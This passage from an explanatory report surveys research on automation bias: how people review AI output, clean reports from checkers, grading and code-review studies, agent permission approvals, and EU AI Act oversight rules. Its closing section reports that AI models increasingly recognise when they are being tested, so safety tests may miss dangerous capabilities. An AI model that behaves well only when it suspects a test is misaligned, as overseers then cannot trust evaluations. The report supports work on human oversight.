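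*AI Watchdog* describes a study in which three other forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The study had 373 participants and examined psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written drafts and the plans behind them. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to answer questions about the assumptions in the plan, some had to say how the result would change if a step were different, and some did both. The questions about assumptions led to less overreliance than the "what if" questions, but none of the designs differed significantly from asking no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered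 the questions about assumptions were less likely to judge the drafts accurately than people who answered none.

Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although the group that saw them overrelied the most. As in the meal experiment, people's opinions of a design did not reliably show whether it worked.

### What a clean report could contain

A clean report has no finding to explain. To justify one, a checker would have to list every defect it looked for and did not find, and verifying that list could take as long as inspecting the work. Explanations have reduced overreliance when they were easier to check than the work itself, and such a list would not meet that condition. A useful addition has to be much shorter, such as a statement of what the checker did not examine or how often it misses defects.

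#### A list of what was checked

A spelling checker could report that it had compared all 200 words with a dictionary but had not looked for wrong dates or for wrong words that were spelled correctly. The writer would then know to look for those errors when rereading.

Buçinca and colleagues' experiment happened to include half of such a list. The screen showed which ingredients the simulated AI had recognised, but not which it had missed. Whenever the AI gave wrong advice, it was because it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed the omission. Yet when the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, people identified the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The wrong suggestion may have distracted them, but the result gives reason to doubt that people will notice on their own what a list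 leaves out, so naming the unchecked items may work better.

The evidence for listing unchecked items is indirect. It comes from the experiments with the spreadsheet warning and the "TRUE" labels on headlines, neither of which attached such a list to a clean report.

#### The chance of a miss

Patients often take a negative result as proof that they don't have a disease, so medical researchers have tested statements explaining that the disease is still possible. According to *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results*, almost a quarter of women with a normal smear result believed they definitely did not have cervical cancer.

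In March 2021, 1,200 British adults imagined that they had taken a rapid coronavirus test and received one of several messages. The researchers then asked what the result meant. The correct answer was "most likely not infectious".

| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "Your coronavirus test result is negative" | 54% |
| The same, plus a sentence saying they were likely not infectious | 71% |
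| Both of these, plus "But there is still a chance you may be infectious" | 89% |
| All of these, plus a diagram with numbers | 91% |

One extra sentence had nearly as much effect as the sentence and diagram together. The extra sentence did not significantly lower people's opinion of the test's accuracy or their willingness to take one in future. Among people who answered correctly, those who received the longer messages were more confident that they had understood (at least 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the shortest message). NIHR (2024), Britain's public funder of health research, reports that the experiment led to a change in the message for everyone in England who received a negative result through the national testing service.

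Participants expected to take about the same precautions whichever message they had read, so the result does not show that the sentence changed what people would do. However, their ratings averaged 6.4 out of 7, which left little room for an increase. The correct answer also closely resembled the wording of the longer messages, so some participants may simply have recognised it.

Li, Kalra and colleagues (2024), in *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests*, randomly assigned 226 Australian adults to see a home test's accuracy as measured in ordinary use, the manufacturer's figures or no figures. In ordinary use, the test had detected only 52% of infections. Participants then imagined having a sore throat and testing negative after a dinner with three infected people. Of those shown the measured accuracy, 63% said they would stay at home, compared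 with 49% of those shown no figures. The difference could be due to chance, with a margin of error from −2 to 30 percentage points.

In another scenario, where the person had caught symptoms from someone they lived with, seeing the measured accuracy may even have had an unwanted effect. Of the people who saw it, 53% said they would avoid visiting vulnerable people, compared with 73% of those who saw no figures. Some may have thought the question irrelevant because they planned to stay at home, but the share planning to do so was only 8 points higher in that group.

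A miss rate is also hard to interpret on its own. The diagram in the British experiment was based on 1% of people being infected and the test missing half of them. By Bayes' rule, a negative result would leave a 0.5% chance of infection. Li and colleagues assumed a 50% chance of infection before the test. With nearly the same miss rate, the chance of infection after a negative result would be about one in three, although they put it at 25%. A checker that reports only its sensitivity leaves this calculation to the user. Reporting how many of every 100 items with a clean report are still defective would be more useful, if someone has measured this on similar work.

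In both experiments, people imagined a result and had no work to inspect. The experiments show that a short statement can correct what people think a negative result means, but not that it would make anyone search a spreadsheet for longer.

#### Planted errors

An organisation can measure a checker's sensitivity, the share of errors it catches, by planting errors in copies of real work. If the organisation planted 20 errors and the checker reported 12, the estimated sensitivity would be 60%, though with so few errors the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A clean report could then include the result of a recent test. Planting an error in the work itself would also reveal a checker that had failed to read the file, because it would not report the error.

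Planted errors can also measure what people miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection* cites a study that slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into ordinary clinical reading, where trained readers missed it 30% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues used planted errors to measure overreliance. Neither study tested whether people search more carefully when they know that some of the work contains planted errors.

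Planted errors might help people find real ones. In a laboratory search task that the same paper describes, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Defects are similarly rare after a clean report from a good checker, and planting errors would make them more common. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones that checkers and people actually miss, because obvious errors would make both look better than they are. Someone would also have to remove every planted error before the work went out.

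## Human review in practice and the rules that depend on it

Schools, employers and software companies often rely on a person to catch an automated system's mistakes. This works only if the person notices the mistakes and is willing to overrule the system. Two large experiments used tasks close to this kind of work, and surveys and project records from 2026 cover programmers who oversee AI. None of this research compared a clean report with no report, so it can't isolate the effect of a clean report.

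### When correcting the AI takes effort

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with one figure to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some wrong. Some randomly selected participants also had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

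People who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for people who did not have to type anything). Because the researchers assigned the typing at random, it must have made people more reluctant to object.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each mistake does. A wrong figure in a published database may do more harm than a right one that somebody has to look up again. Disputing a clean report also takes extra effort, since the reviewer must first find a defect. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the figures and another correct them, but they did not test this.

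People caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had supposedly got a digit wrong, and about 77% of those in which it had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, although the rules were on the screen. They were best at finding wrong digits, which a simple program could also find because a figure with a wrong digit usually appears nowhere in the table.

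In the emissions task, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Students in the space-capsule experiment did check more after they saw the aid fail, but emissions participants who overlooked the early errors had no reason to become more careful.

Some participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. The researchers measured these attitudes but could not assign them, so something else about these people might explain the difference.

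### Teachers reviewing wrong scores

In the emissions experiment, every figure supposedly came from an AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether the source matters. In its experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's work with a score of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved 8 points, and others saw work with one, which deserved 2. Each teacher then rescored the work.

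| Average distance from the fair score | Score attributed to a colleague | Score attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work deserved 8 (the 5 was too harsh) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Work deserved 2 (the 5 was too lenient) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Teachers corrected less of a harsh error when they thought an AI had made it. The AI label increased the remaining error by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. The labels were assigned at random, so they are the likely cause of the difference.

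The suggested score strongly influenced teachers' grades, whoever it came from. A teacher who kept the harsh 5 would have been 3 points off, and teachers removed only about half of that error on average, even with the checklist in front of them. But no group graded the work without a suggested score, so part of the remaining gap may reflect teachers' own views of what the answers deserved.

A lenient score is more like a clean report than a harsh score is, because it passes over mistakes in the work. The AI label made no clear difference for lenient scores, although the margin of error was wide (−0.63 to 0.41 points). The checklist also pointed out every mistake, so teachers did not have to search for them. The experiment can therefore show how willing teachers were to overrule a score, but not whether a reassuring score would stop them from looking for mistakes.

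Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seemed competent and responsible. That explanation fits poorly with their own finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader, even when it was harsh. Teachers gave these ratings after grading the work, so the ratings may partly be a justification of what they had done.

A low opinion of AI did not stop teachers from deferring to it, just as it had not stopped Skitka's students from making omission errors. The effect of the AI label was clearest among younger teachers and those more confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

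### What programmers say about their reviews

Programmers who review code now often have an AI's comments beside it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said AI had made it worse. Yet 46% said that when they relied on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

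Both answers can be true, because an AI's comments may raise the total number of problems found while the person finds fewer of them. The survey recorded opinions and did not count missed defects, so it can't show whether this happens.

Fifty-four percent of the developers said that AI comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time. They could see this by comparing the AI's comments with their own and their colleagues'. Knowing about the misses did not solve the problem of overreliance. The interviews and survey turned up helpful strategies for the other main difficulties with AI review, but none for this one.

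Developers also reported having less time for each change. Since AI began writing code, 47% said they more often reviewed changes less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. 60% said they more often received changes that were too large. A heavier workload may therefore explain the shallower reviews, even if trust has not increased.

Developers who used AI for reviewing had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not, but it is again unclear which caused which. The interviews suggest that developers turned to AI because they were already overloaded. Only about 9% of the developers who received the survey gave usable answers, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

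One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed its intended problem but introduced a fault that affected how people viewed their email. The team noticed the fault only after accepting the change. A case like this shows how a plausible change can get past a reviewer, but not how often.

### Approving what an agent does

AI agents that write code may also ask permission to run a command, install software or open a file. A harmful action may leave no trace in the finished code, so a careful code review may miss it.

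Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use these agents and asked about seven types of action. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

These approvals are not necessarily careless, since someone who has allowed the same harmless command a hundred times has little reason to study it again. Developers also seem to have paid some attention to risk. They were least likely to skip careful review when a request involved reading passwords and other sensitive files (21% often skipped it) and most likely to skip it when a request involved access to the internet and connected tools (36%).

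Other answers are harder to explain as sensible reliance on the agents. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though knowing of incidents probably does not make people careless.

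The answers describe what people remember doing, and the sample was not representative of developers in general. The survey also covered permission requests rather than checkers' reports. People may give a clean report even less thought, because it doesn't call for a decision about a specific action as a permission request does.

### Fewer comments for each line of code

Project records don't rely on people's memory. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined changes to public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Their main analysis separated out accounts that submit changes in bulk.

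By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed code as in early 2024 on changes with signs of AI use, and 46% as many on other changes. The share of these other changes that received a human review stayed close to 80%, so a manager who tracked only that share would have missed the decline in comments.

Reviewers may be working as hard as before, or slightly harder, but spreading their effort over far more code. The amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted almost tripled over the same period. Someone who reviewed three times as much code and left 46% as many comments per line would write about 40% more comments in total.

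Comments may also have become sparser because AI reviewers make the minor comments that people used to make, or because the code contains fewer obvious mistakes. Some AI-written changes carry no sign of their origin, so the two groups of changes overlap. The records show that comments became sparser, but they cannot show that reliance on AI was the reason or that more defects got through.

### What Article 14 requires

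The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses students. Ordinary spelling checkers and code scanners generally fall outside this class.

Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

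The article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch and, as Bodkin and colleagues note, does not clearly specify how much they need to understand. Its emphasis on awareness is also a weakness. Training that explained omission errors did not reduce them in Skitka's cockpit experiment, and the developers who knew about incidents with agents did not report checking more closely. Awareness may be necessary, but a provider that only adds a paragraph about automation bias to its manual has little evidence that overseers will miss fewer errors.

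Article 14 does not apply yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in eight listed areas, such as hiring and education. Systems built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the human-oversight obligations for the eight areas.

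### Protection and false assurance

A reviewer can miss many of a system's errors and still be useful, because without review all of the errors would get through. In the emissions experiment, only three of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were right, so someone who accepted everything would have been right 43% of the time. Participants were right about 67% of the time. Second readers in the breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues also caught some of the cancers that first readers had missed.

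Reviewers can also have information that the system lacks. Teachers in the grading study mentioned illness, learning difficulties and lessons that students had missed because a teacher was absent. A reviewer with such information is less likely to repeat the system's mistakes than one who sees only the data the system used.

The benefit of human review shrinks as the system improves. Suppose reviewers judge 67% of figures correctly, whether the figures are right or wrong. If the AI was right more than 67% of the time, accepting every figure would be more accurate than relying on the reviewers' judgments. Review could still be worthwhile if a missed error did much more harm than a needless correction.

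False assurance arises when an organisation counts on more protection than its reviewers provide. Suppose a school will use a grading system only if no more than 1 score in 100 is seriously wrong after review. The system gets 4 in 100 seriously wrong, and the school assumes teachers will catch 3 of them. If they catch only 1, 3 wrong scores remain. The review has reduced the errors, but the school adopted a system it would otherwise have rejected because it expected the review to catch more.

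A hiring experiment shows that a human reviewer may add little. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that participants showed little bias when they chose between job applicants without AI suggestions. When the suggestions were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time. An employer could truthfully say that a person had made every decision, even though nearly all of the decisions matched the AI's picks. The participants were following explicit recommendations, so this too is evidence more about commission errors than about the effect of a clean report.

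The reviewer may also take the blame for errors that nobody could reasonably have expected them to catch. Researchers call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. But accountability can help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Accountability is most likely to work when reviewers have the time and information to check properly.

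Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher who worked on the grading experiment, argues that oversight needs structured checks and clear accountability. "Putting a human in the loop is not enough on its own," she said in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. On this view, an organisation that counts human review as a safeguard should measure what its reviewers catch, as it would measure a checker's sensitivity.

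Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they approve. Auditors would pick pieces of AI research at short notice and question the people responsible, who would not be allowed to use AI to answer. If those people did not understand the work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a quarter of all the work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would give the auditors a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No company has tried this yet, and a person could explain well how a program works without having looked for its defects.

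### Clean results in AI safety tests

A safety test that finds no problem in an AI model is a clean report, but it is evidence only against the problems that the test could have detected. A test of whether a model gives dangerous instructions, for example, is little evidence about whether it hides its mistakes when it writes code. The result is also harder to interpret if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it has become more common for models to do this, so tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities. A model that suspects a test will not necessarily behave worse in ordinary use, but if safe and unsafe models would both behave well whenever they suspected a test, their good behaviour then would do little to distinguish them.
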